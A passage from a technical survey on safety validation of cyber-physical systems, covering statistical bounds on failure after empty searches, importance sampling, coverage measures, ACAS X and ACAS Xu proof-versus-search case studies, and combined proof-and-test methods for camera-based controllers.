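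Part-X's result for AT51 with free inputs is more clearly wrong. It again found nothing and reported zero, but random sampling with the same control points found a counterexample in one of its ten runs. Part-X also reported zero for the aircraft benchmark, which Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimisation falsified in every run. The two aircraft results come from different years, though, and a slightly different starting altitude could explain the contradiction.

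A result of zero also depends on the chosen confidence level. Khandait writes that where Part-X gives no estimate at 95%, it gives one at higher levels. For SC with constrained inputs, Part-X found no failure but gave an upper limit of 27 in a million, which is more useful than zero.

Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *Part-X*, suggest that engineers add tests until the estimate reaches the confidence they want. With AT51, a team following this advice would have stopped at an estimate of zero and missed the failure. It is safer to use Part-X to divide the space and then check its labels with new random tests. If 300 random runs in the regions labelled as satisfying the requirement all pass, at most 1% of that space violates it, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the Gaussian process.

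### Estimating how often the system fails

Engineers often want to estimate the probability of a rare failure under a realistic disturbance model. AST maximises the density of the most likely path, which does not give that probability. Random simulation can estimate it, but needs about 100/P runs to estimate a probability P with a standard error of 10% of P. The two kinds of failure in the radar example have a combined probability of 33 in a million, so estimating it this precisely would take about three million runs.

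Importance sampling needs far fewer if it works well. It draws disturbances from another distribution, q, under which failures are common, and corrects for this with weights:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ 1{run i fails} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the sampling distribution q makes a failing run 1,000 times as likely as the disturbance model p does, the run counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The choice of q can hide a whole group of failures. Suppose engineers run AST on the radar example and centre q on the failure it returns, which has five errors of 1.5 sigma. About 3% of runs now fail. After 10,000 runs, the estimated failure probability would typically be 1.3 in a million, with a standard error of 0.2 in a million. It looks precise but is too low by a factor of 25, because it leaves out the single 4-sigma error that causes most failures. If the critical step for that error isn't one of the five, q doesn't make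 the error any more likely, and it has only a 27% chance of appearing in those runs. Even if it appeared, its typical weight of 0.004 would add only 0.4 in a million to the estimate.

Engineers could instead double the standard deviation of every error. The large error would then appear in about 230 of the 10,000 runs, but the weights would vary so much that the standard error would be about 60% of the estimate. This approach is less precise but much more useful, since it reveals the main cause of failure.

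Importance sampling has the same problem as Part-X when no run fails, because its estimate and calculated standard error are then both zero. Drawing some runs from the original disturbance model avoids this, because the ordinary random-test bound applies to those runs.

Bayesian safety validation uses a surrogate model to help choose q. The method selects some runs to explore uncertain areas, some to locate the boundary between passing and failing, and some to sample the predicted failure regions. The 2023 paper that introduced it reports more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer runs, including for a neural network that detects runways. The exploratory runs make it less likely to miss a separate group of failures, but they help less as the number of inputs grows.

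Diffusion and other generative samplers find rare failures efficiently, but they can produce too few to reveal every cause. In Warner and colleagues' truck tests, 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability under their disturbance model. The trained diffusion sampler produced about nine collisions. If a tenth of all collisions had a separate cause, a set of nine independent collisions would include none from that cause 39% of the time. A generative model also learns from earlier runs, so it may never produce a kind of failure that was absent from them.

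Comparing two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many causes of failure both missed. Suppose one search finds eight causes, another finds six, and four causes appear in both. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total as 8 × 6/4 = 12. The searches have found ten, so about two remain. The method assumes that every cause is equally easy to find, but in practice some are much harder to find than others, so the true total is probably higher.

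### What coverage measures leave out

Coverage measures how much of a defined space the tests have examined. In *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues combine how widely a search explored the input space with how thoroughly it examined areas with low robustness scores. In experiments on common benchmarks, the measure distinguished between requirements. It is a sensible way to compare two searches that found nothing, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure, and it depends on robustness being a good guide.

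Another approach counts combinations of parameter values. With ten inputs at ten levels, 1,500 random runs are expected to cover these shares:

| Inputs considered together | Possible combinations of values | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 120,000 | 78% |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 14% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.000015% |

Testing practically every pair of input values would be good evidence against failures that two inputs cause together. It would be weak evidence that AT1 holds, because violating AT1 takes more than two inputs. A count of tested levels also leaves out how the system behaves at values between them.

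Interaction types, such as the cells of EVITA's interaction map, describe what the vehicles did rather than the search's inputs, so they can reveal that 1,500 different inputs all led to the same manoeuvre. But one type can include both safe and unsafe runs, so covering every type does not guarantee finding a failure, just as full branch coverage did not guarantee it in the FITEST experiments.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
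|---|---|---|
| Volume | Share of the input space examined or labelled | How likely the inputs are in use, and small regions that the model smooths over |
| Parameter combinations | Pairs or larger groups of values tested | Failures that need more inputs at once, and values between the levels |
| Interaction types | Kinds of behaviour that occurred | Differences within a type, and types that nobody defined |

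Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because an empty cell tells engineers what to test next.

### Three gaps that more simulation closes unequally

An empty search can miss a real failure for three reasons. The failing input may be within the permitted ranges but untested, it may be outside the ranges, or the failure may depend on something that the simulator doesn't represent. If the tests follow the real distribution within the ranges, the probabilities add up to an upper bound:

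P(real failure) ≤ a + b + c,

where a is the bound from the simulated tests, b is the probability that real conditions fall outside the ranges, and c is the probability that the system fails in reality although the simulator predicts a pass.

Suppose a team has 1,500 clean runs, so a is 0.2%, and estimates b and c at 1% each. The total is 2.2%. With 1,000 times as many clean runs, a falls to 0.0002%, but the total is still about 2%.

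Reducing b requires changing the set-up. Engineers can compare the ranges with recorded driving, widen them where necessary and run new tests. The comparison should include the control points and the interpolation, which also exclude some signals. If none of 300 randomly selected trips falls outside the ranges, b is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Widening the ranges usually makes the search harder, so a may rise as b falls.

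Reducing c requires evidence from outside the simulator, since more simulated runs do not reduce it. Transfer tests on a track can help measure c, but they usually include few runs. In the pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues, all five track runs of comfortable passes were safe, but even if those runs were independent, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

For interaction failures, b and c may matter more than a. A team chooses its ranges and builds its simulator from the interactions it already knows about, so an unexpected one may be missing from both. If the search never varies the delay between two components, running it for another month won't reveal a failure that the delay causes.

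### What a report of an empty search should state

"We ran 1,500 tests and found no failures" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the result. A useful report would include:

- the version of the system, the exact formula and the length of each run
- the range of every disturbance, the control points, the interpolation and the starting states, with a reason for each limit
- the number of independent random runs, the distribution they came from and the resulting bound
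- the optimiser's method and settings, its lowest score, the input that produced it, and how many planted or known faults the same search found
- the number of runs that set off the requirement's trigger, if it has one. If only 30 of 1,500 random runs did, the bound on failure after a trigger is about 10%, not 0.2%.
- every run that the team discarded. If 15 of 1,500 ended in simulator errors and each could hide a violation, the bound rises from 0.2% to about 1.5%.
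- the assumptions behind any model-based estimate, and how well the model predicted new random runs
- the coverage measure, and which parts of the space remain untested
- the evidence that the simulator matches the real system, including how many real tests support it

The main finding from the random tests of AT1 might read: "In 15,000 independent simulations with uniformly drawn throttle and brake values, the car never broke the speed limit in the first 20 seconds. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.02% of such inputs would break it. We did not separately test full throttle held for the whole 20 seconds." A reader who ran that missing test would find the counterexample in one run.

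## What searches find that compositional proofs miss, and the reverse

Engineers have rarely applied both a serious proof and a serious search to the same system. ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues tested with adaptive stress testing (AST), is an exception. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) applied mathematical proof to the same development version, Run 13. The proof work was part of the official programme. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) records that its group became the independent verification team for ACAS X in 2013.

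ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It relies on a large table of scores, which its designers computed by optimisation. In flight, the software interpolates between table entries and issues the advisory with the best score. Both studies count a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, as a failure.

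### A theorem about straight-line encounters

Jeannin and colleagues divided the work into a theorem about advisories in general and a check of the actual table. In simplified form, the theorem is

(C holds at the start) → [(advise; pilot responds; aircraft move)*] (r > 500 or |h| > 100),

where r is the horizontal distance in feet and h the vertical one. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star allows any number of rounds. C is a condition on the positions, speeds and current advisory, and every new advisory must satisfy it too. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

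- ACAS X knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision avoidance system.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, but its vertical speed can change.
- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and then accelerates at g/4 or more. For a strengthened advisory, the figures are 3 seconds and g/3.

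C is derived from the least that a compliant pilot can achieve. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, and one pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot responds immediately at g/4, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and is 100 feet above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. A late response is much worse, because in the model the pilot may accelerate at g/3 in the wrong direction during the delay. With a 3-second delay, the worst compliant pilot needs 17 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, so the advisory satisfies C only if the intruder is more than 17 seconds away.

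The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the argument for every compliant pilot, which covers infinitely many flight paths. The team wrote C in two equivalent forms. As *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains, the form that quantifies over time simplifies the proof but takes too long to evaluate on an aircraft.

This has the structure of a compositional proof. The advisory logic guarantees C, the pilot guarantees compliance, and together these rule out a near-collision with an intruder flying straight. It remained to check whether the real table guarantees C.

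### Fifteen billion table entries

Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 entries, but left out one recently added advisory for encounters with several aircraft. They counted an entry as a counterexample if its advisory violated C and another available advisory would have satisfied it. They found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the entries) with a 3-second delay and 15.6 billion with an immediate response.

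The other 97.7% includes entries for which no advisory satisfies C, so it does not measure safety. This probably also explains why a slower pilot produces fewer counterexamples, since a delay leaves more situations with no safe alternative.

One counterexample exposed a real design fault. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. Without intervention, they would pass with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The table advises "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically and almost at the same point horizontally. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve.

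Other counterexamples matter less. In one, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute, twice the top of the range that the team considers typical. The check gives every entry equal weight, so the 15 billion figure doesn't show how often pilots would receive bad advice. Many counterexamples are harmless in practice, because C assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while ACAS X can issue a new one every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proved a more permissive condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the collision.

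They also describe the comparison with the table as a thorough test rather than a verification. It took about eight days on a 10-node cluster but covered only the stored entries. Between entries, interpolation can select an advisory that isn't the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

### What adaptive stress testing found

Lee and colleagues put a copy of the compiled software in every simulated aircraft. The search controlled the pilots' actions when they had no advisory to follow, and it still controlled turns and airspeed changes during an advisory.

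| What the search looked for | Version of ACAS X | Starting positions | Iterations for each | Starts that led to a near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure with two aircraft | Run 13 | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Failure with three aircraft | Run 13 | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | Run 15 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | Run 15 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

The team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst, so the 18% is not an accident rate. It also can't be compared with the 25% for three aircraft, because those aircraft all started on courses towards a single point.

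Several of the two-aircraft failures depend on the pilot's delay. In one, ACAS X advises a climb, but the aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responds, so the pilot starts climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot needs another three seconds to react, and the near-collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. The pilot behaves exactly as specified. The aircraft are also turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues say most of the failures they found had more than one cause.

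The table check had found a related problem that involved no turning. In one of its counterexamples, the pilot steepens a climb for three seconds before obeying a "do not climb" advisory, which brings the aircraft close to the intruder's path. Lee and colleagues also found failures in which pilots first manoeuvred against the advisory, though ACAS X resolved most such cases. This weakness is more credible because two very different methods found it.

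The three-aircraft search found a failure that the theorem could not have covered. When two aircraft are in conflict, their systems exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level and lets them pass above or below. In some encounters, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages. All three are then told to hold the same vertical speed, so they gain no separation, and a near-collision follows after 38 seconds. Each pairwise exchange works as designed, and the failure occurs only with three aircraft. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, so the search independently confirmed it.

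### ACAS X against TCAS

The last two rows of the table give the results of differential AST on ACAS X and TCAS, the older system ACAS X was meant to replace. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths for each start. Of the 27,000 paths, only ACAS X failed in 28 and only TCAS failed in 39.

They describe this as 39% more failures for TCAS, but ten paths from one start can be variations on the same event. The number of starts is a better measure. TCAS alone failed from 22 starts, and ACAS X alone failed from 10. If the systems were equally likely to fail alone, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Ordinary simulation is better for estimating failure rates. In 75 million simulated encounters, the risk of a near-collision was 17% lower with ACAS X.

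Differential AST is more useful for explaining the differences between ACAS X and TCAS. ACAS X alerts later, which helped it halve the number of alerts on one large set of encounters. In several of the ACAS X failures, aircraft were climbing or turning so fast that the late advisory left too little time, while TCAS alerted earlier and avoided the conflict.

One TCAS failure is a typical feedback problem. TCAS issues its advisories just as the aircraft cross in altitude. The advisories would be right if the pilots responded instantly, but following them five seconds later steers the aircraft back towards each other. TCAS then reverses the advisories, the aircraft cross again before the pilots react, and the third crossing is a near-collision.

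The simulator included neither sensor noise nor air traffic controllers. Every pilot complied perfectly after exactly five seconds, or three for a later advisory, so the search could not test a pilot who took eight seconds or ignored the advisory. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Neither the theorem nor this search could have revealed that kind of failure, because neither included a controller.

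### Networks that pass alone and collide in the loop

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs. To save memory, researchers compressed an early version of its table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, and these networks became a standard test for verification tools. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) reports that researchers have verified about 50 safety-related properties of the networks. One is that a network doesn't alert when the intruder is far away and much slower, and another is that it advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

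Each property concerns the output of a network at a single moment. A collision depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the whole loop, working backwards from the collision:

1. They divided all near-collision states into about 1.27 million small sets, by position, speed, heading and previous command.
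2. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on every grid point and kept the states in which a network would have issued the command that led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. The second outcome is a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

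Rounding leaves a finite number of cases to check, but it changes the system slightly. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path with the original networks and no rounding, and used a finer grid if the collision disappeared. They usually found and confirmed a collision within a minute.

The assumptions favored ACAS Xu: perfect sensors, immediate execution of its commands, and an intruder that flies straight. Even so, in one case the system turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path after the aircraft had already left it. In another, the aircraft collided after 159 seconds, probably because one of the network's inputs jumped. The angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different number, and the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

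A search in a simulator could have found some of these collisions, but Bak and Tran used a formal method. Their analysis improved on the earlier proofs by including the aircraft's motion and the repeated decisions. As with the five cars, the earlier proofs had covered only the component.

### Failures too narrow for random tests

In the same study, Bak and Tran measured what random testing would have found by running 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the altitudes converging. They chose starting positions, headings and speeds at random.

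| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a random collision (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a collision found backwards (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

With converging altitudes, about 93% of batches would contain no collision. A team with one such batch could correctly report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than two random encounters in a million end in a collision. The system would still be unsafe, but nothing in the 1.5 million runs would show it. An engineer looking only at the speeds in the random failures might also conclude that the problem is confined to slow aircraft.

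Bak and Tran compared their method only with random sampling. AST or a falsification tool would probably have done better, because the distance between two aircraft is a useful score for guiding a search. But a search limited to runs of at most 50 seconds, as in the ACAS X study, could not have produced the 159-second case.

Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the pilot's own aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which no search could do. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the system was unsafe. The proof covers the version with rounding, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way to benefit from it. Bak and Tran suggest that designers might accept the small loss of performance from rounding in return for a system they can verify.

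### How a valid proof and a real failure coexist

No theorem was wrong in any of these cases. A correct proof can miss a failure in four main ways, and whether a search finds the failure depends on what the simulator contains.

| Gap in the proof | Example | Would a search expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | The intruder flies straight | Yes, if the environment model lets the intruder turn and climb |
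| Omitted variable | A third aircraft and its coordination messages | Yes, if the simulator includes it, even if nobody suspected that it mattered |
| Component property too weak for the loop | A network turns when the intruder is ahead, but the aircraft still collide | Yes, if the simulator closes the loop, runs for long enough and the failure isn't too narrow to find |
| Wrong requirement | Two aircraft count as safe if they are apart at each whole second | Only if someone scores the runs against a different requirement |

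Searches help most when a proof rests on a false assumption that the search does not share. Lee and colleagues took their pilots' intended manoeuvres from a model based on radar data for the whole of US airspace, so turning intruders appeared in the simulations without anyone having to specify them.

An omitted variable is harder to deal with because nobody has written down a premise that a reviewer could question. Running the real software helps if the variable is inside it, as the coordination logic was, but somebody still has to add anything outside the software, such as sensor noise or an air traffic controller, to the environment model.

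When a component property is too weak to rule out a failure, a closed-loop proof can expose that failure without a simulator, as it did for ACAS Xu. The proof will not miss the failure just because it occurs in a narrow range of conditions.

Searches help least when the requirement itself is wrong. Bak and Tran state that they checked for collisions once a second. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. A search that used the same one-second readings would miss this too. The remedy is to change the requirement or have someone review the runs that met it by the smallest margin.

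### What closed-loop proofs can handle in 2026

Proof tools for neural controllers have improved a lot since the first work on single networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which every tool must analyse the controller and the physical system together. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. On a cruise control benchmark, all four took at most 3.2 seconds to prove that a car with a neural controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake.

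Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a simplified ACAS X with nine small networks. The pilot's own aircraft starts about 131 feet above the intruder, descending, and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. In the original problem, the pilot may choose among up to three accelerations each second. The three tools with results simplified this by assuming that the pilot always makes the middle choice or, for two of the tools, always the choice that brings the aircraft closer together.

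| Starting descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

Each answer took less than half a second. In the second row, the result depends on how strongly the pilot responds, even though the network is the same. Stopping a descent of 22.5 feet per second takes about 31 feet at g/4 and 27 feet at the middle acceleration, and the aircraft may have only 29 feet to spare.

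Ten seconds with three options each allow up to 59,049 sequences of pilot responses for one start, and a fixed rule tests only one of them. Taking the worst choice at each second is a sensible guess at the worst sequence, but the tools did not prove that it is. The requirement also covers only height, and the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end, so the violations are not near-collisions in the ordinary sense. This requirement is harmless as a test of software but would be wrong for certifying an aircraft.

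A difference in timing can also reverse a verdict. Three tools proved that a neural controller that updates every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its target range on time. A fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a run that misses the target. A proof for either version of a controller, continuous or sampled, therefore doesn't cover a system that has the other installed.

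The competition's networks are still small, with at most about 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the starting ranges are often narrow. In the cruise control benchmark, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2. A drone benchmark with wider ranges took one tool 33 seconds and another 58 minutes, and a third could not solve it. Nobody has yet solved a spacecraft docking problem with a nonlinear safety rule, although its controller is fairly simple. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, and most of the year's progress was in speed.

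A more important limit for interaction failures is that none of the 12 benchmarks contains a second agent that reacts. The lead car follows a script, the intruder flies straight and the obstacle stands still. A proof about three aircraft that all run ACAS X and respond to one another would be far beyond anything in this competition.

Theorem proving has gone further in that direction, with simpler rules in place of the networks. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently, and the intruder may change its vertical speed or, in one model, its horizontal direction. They prove that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This theorem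 covers much more intruder behaviour than the 2015 one, but it guarantees only that a safe response exists, whereas the earlier theorem covers every compliant response.

### The argument between proof and search

The best argument for proofs is that their assumptions are written down, so anyone can check them. For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues listed in 2015 what their model left out: turns, intruders with their own collision avoidance, and encounters with more than two aircraft. The failures that Lee and colleagues later described involve exactly these cases, so a reader of the proof would have known where to look for them.

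Researchers using a theorem prover also have to state some assumptions explicitly, because the proof fails without them. Cleaveland and colleagues had to limit the intruder's vertical acceleration, since no strategy can escape a strictly more agile aircraft. A simulator, by contrast, will run with any default value, so a pilot delay of exactly five seconds can stay in the code for years without anyone questioning it.

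But this applies only to what is in the model. Leaving out sensor noise does not stop a proof from succeeding, and the assumption of perfect sensing is visible only if the paper states it. Jeannin and colleagues stated it, but the survey by Li and colleagues suggested that many others don't.

Searches also run the real software. The theorem and the table check covered the stored scores, but not the interpolation between them, the tracking of other aircraft or the coordination messages. The compiled program contained all of these, and the three-aircraft failure came from one of them. The search found the failure without anyone having to model or understand the coordination logic.

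Proof advocates can fairly answer that only the software was real, and that the pilots, sensors and aircraft were models with assumptions as strong as some of those in the theorem. When the search found no near-collision, as in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether, in a given system, the model is more likely to leave out something important or the search is more likely to overlook a failure within the model. For a single aircraft and a straight-flying intruder, the physics is simple and the model is probably good enough, so the greater risk is that a search misses a narrow failure among billions of table entries. Proof is the better tool there, and it found a fault that matches none of the failure types in the AST study. With several aircraft that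 all react, the model is more likely to leave out something important. No published proof covers the ACAS X software in that setting, and a search that runs the software is the better choice for now.

The evidence that searches and proofs find different failures comes mostly from one family of systems, and the studies weren't designed to compare the two methods. The table check examined every stored state once, while the search examined 200 starting positions in great depth. A fair comparison would give both methods the same encounters, assumptions about pilots and set of known faults to find.

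## Using searches and proofs together

Engineers can use both searches and proofs on the same system. A proof can show them where to search, and a search can test the assumptions that a proof depends on. Researchers have built several such combinations, many of them for vehicles that use a camera and a neural network, since nobody can write a complete specification for such a network or prove that it meets one.

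### Searching where a misreading matters

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested an emergency braking system that uses an image classifier to spot obstacles. One picture contains 1.8 million colour values, far too many to search directly. Their method, compositional falsification, splits the work:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and use Breach to find which starting speeds and distances are safe.
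2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. The paper calls these the region of uncertainty.
4. Test the real classifier on its own, using pictures that match those starts, and record its mistakes.
5. Run the whole system with those mistakes to see which ones cause a collision.

In their example, a car starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system depends on the classifier. The team generated pictures of a car on a desert road by varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A sample of 1,000 pictures showed that AlexNet, one of the two classifiers they tested, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. These are some of the full simulations with AlexNet:

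| Speed (mph) | Distance (m) | Picture | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Missed, car in the middle | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Missed, car in the middle | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | Recognised, car on the right | +9.09 |
| 25 | 45 | Missed | +7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | Missed | +9.93 |

The last two rows show harmless mistakes. The other classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, which was also harmless because radar covers that distance. Testing the classifier alone would have counted all of these mistakes equally.

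In the first row, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 metres by braking gently, at about 2.1 m/s². The missed picture is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the crash, and the simulated braking logic probably contributes to it.

The region of uncertainty can also leave out real failures, because a classifier that keeps changing its answer may be worse than one that is always wrong. It could make the car brake and release repeatedly, and the car might crash from a start that is safe whether the classifier is always right or always wrong. Dreossi and colleagues allow engineers to skip step 2 and search every start that is safe with a perfect classifier, which takes longer but avoids the problem. The pictures are also limited, since three numbers and one desert road cover very little of what a camera records.

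### Testing an assumption, or learning one

A search can also target a contract's assumption. Engineers write the assumption as an STL requirement on the signals that enter the component, then search for a run in which the rest of the system violates it. For the last follower in the five-car line, the score would be 15 km/h minus the largest speed swing ahead. The proof doesn't cover a run that violates the assumption, although a violation doesn't always make the whole system fail.

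Often nobody has written the assumption down. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes EPIcuRus, a tool that learns assumptions from tests. It runs a component on many inputs, labels each run a pass or a failure, and learns a condition that separates the two. A model checker then tries to prove that the component meets its requirement whenever the condition holds. If the proof fails, the tool runs more tests and tries again until it runs out of time.

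The original version used decision trees, which can only compare one signal at a time with a constant. Suppose a component works whenever two non-negative inputs, x and y, add up to at most 10. The best condition that limits each input separately, "x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 5", is sound but covers only half of the safe inputs. The newer version uses genetic programming, which combines and mutates candidate formulas, so it can learn "x + y ≤ 10" directly. It found a provably sound assumption in 31 of 32 cases, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

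More complicated assumptions are also harder to prove. For the attitude controller of a small satellite, the engineers' own assumption was a formula with ten terms. EPIcuRus produced an assumption close to it only when the team dropped the proof requirement. With the requirement in place, the tool produced a simpler, more restrictive assumption in about six hours. Gaaloul and colleagues report that the engineers found this assumption useful too.

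A learned assumption describes what the component needs from the rest of the system, so engineers still have to check that the system provides it.

### Deriving what the camera must get right

Boeing's experimental taxiing system uses a network called TaxiNet to estimate an aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the taxiway's centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the taxiway's direction.

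In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave the camera and the network out of the proof and calculate what estimates these components would have to produce for the proof to hold. They first check that the controller keeps the aircraft safe if every estimate is correct. Then they allow any estimate at every step and work backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead there. Ruling these out leaves the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe.

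In the simplest version, three ranges of position and three of heading give nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable because they make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. Engineers can test the network against this rule using single labelled pictures, without a simulator.

In operation, the aircraft has only estimates of its position, so the team also derived an assumption about the estimates alone, which a run-time monitor can check. The monitor is small, with 301 states for 303 possible estimates, and a model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft stays safe with the simplest version. For both networks tested, though, the probability that the estimates will break the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Engineers therefore have to decide what the aircraft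 should do, such as stop, when the monitor detects a violation.

The guarantee also depends on the model of how the aircraft moves. If the aircraft starts on the line and pointing along it, the monitor will accept estimates that mean "go straight" indefinitely. The modelled aircraft never drifts, but a crosswind could push a real one off the taxiway without triggering the monitor.

The same group estimated how often TaxiNet makes mistakes. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran the network on 11,108 pictures and compared its estimates with the truth. These are the results for heading:

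| True range | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The table replaces the camera and the network in the model. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true heading. A model checker calculates the probability of leaving the taxiway. The 0% comes from 2,101 pictures, so with 95% confidence the true figure could be as high as 0.14%. The study calculates confidence intervals for the final result to allow for this kind of uncertainty.

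Like the disturbance model in the truck tests, this model treats the errors at different steps as independent. The taxiing study adds a check on each picture, which 82.1% of pictures pass, and the aircraft takes another picture if one fails. If failures were independent, three in a row would have a probability of only 0.6%. But in fog or low sun, the next picture will look much like the last, so repeated failures are probably far more common. The analysis also assumes that pictures in service resemble those in the test set.

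Conditions can change during a journey, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, 2025) extends the approach to sequences of scenarios and gives a bound on the error probability that holds whatever their order.

### Proving some conditions and testing the rest

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions in one argument. In its braking example, a car measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees it if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports. This proof covers 35% of the scenes, and the tool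 runs all its simulations on the other 65%.

In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind, and the proof covers 53% of the scenes. After eight hours of testing, the combined method showed that the drone meets its requirement in at least 99.81% of scenes, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. This gain is about what one would expect if no test failed. Testing alone leaves a possible failure rate of up to 0.39%, and applying that rate only to the 47% of scenes the proof doesn't cover gives 0.18%, close to the combined method's 0.19%.

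The braking result is harder to explain. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a lower bound of 91.55%, and the combined method gave a higher one in 15 minutes. Extra tests can't account for such a large difference. One explanation is that some of the whole-system tests failed in conditions covered by the safety proof, which would mean the simulated sensors sometimes didn't meet their makers' guarantees. The higher bound would then depend on trusting the guarantees more than the simulator.

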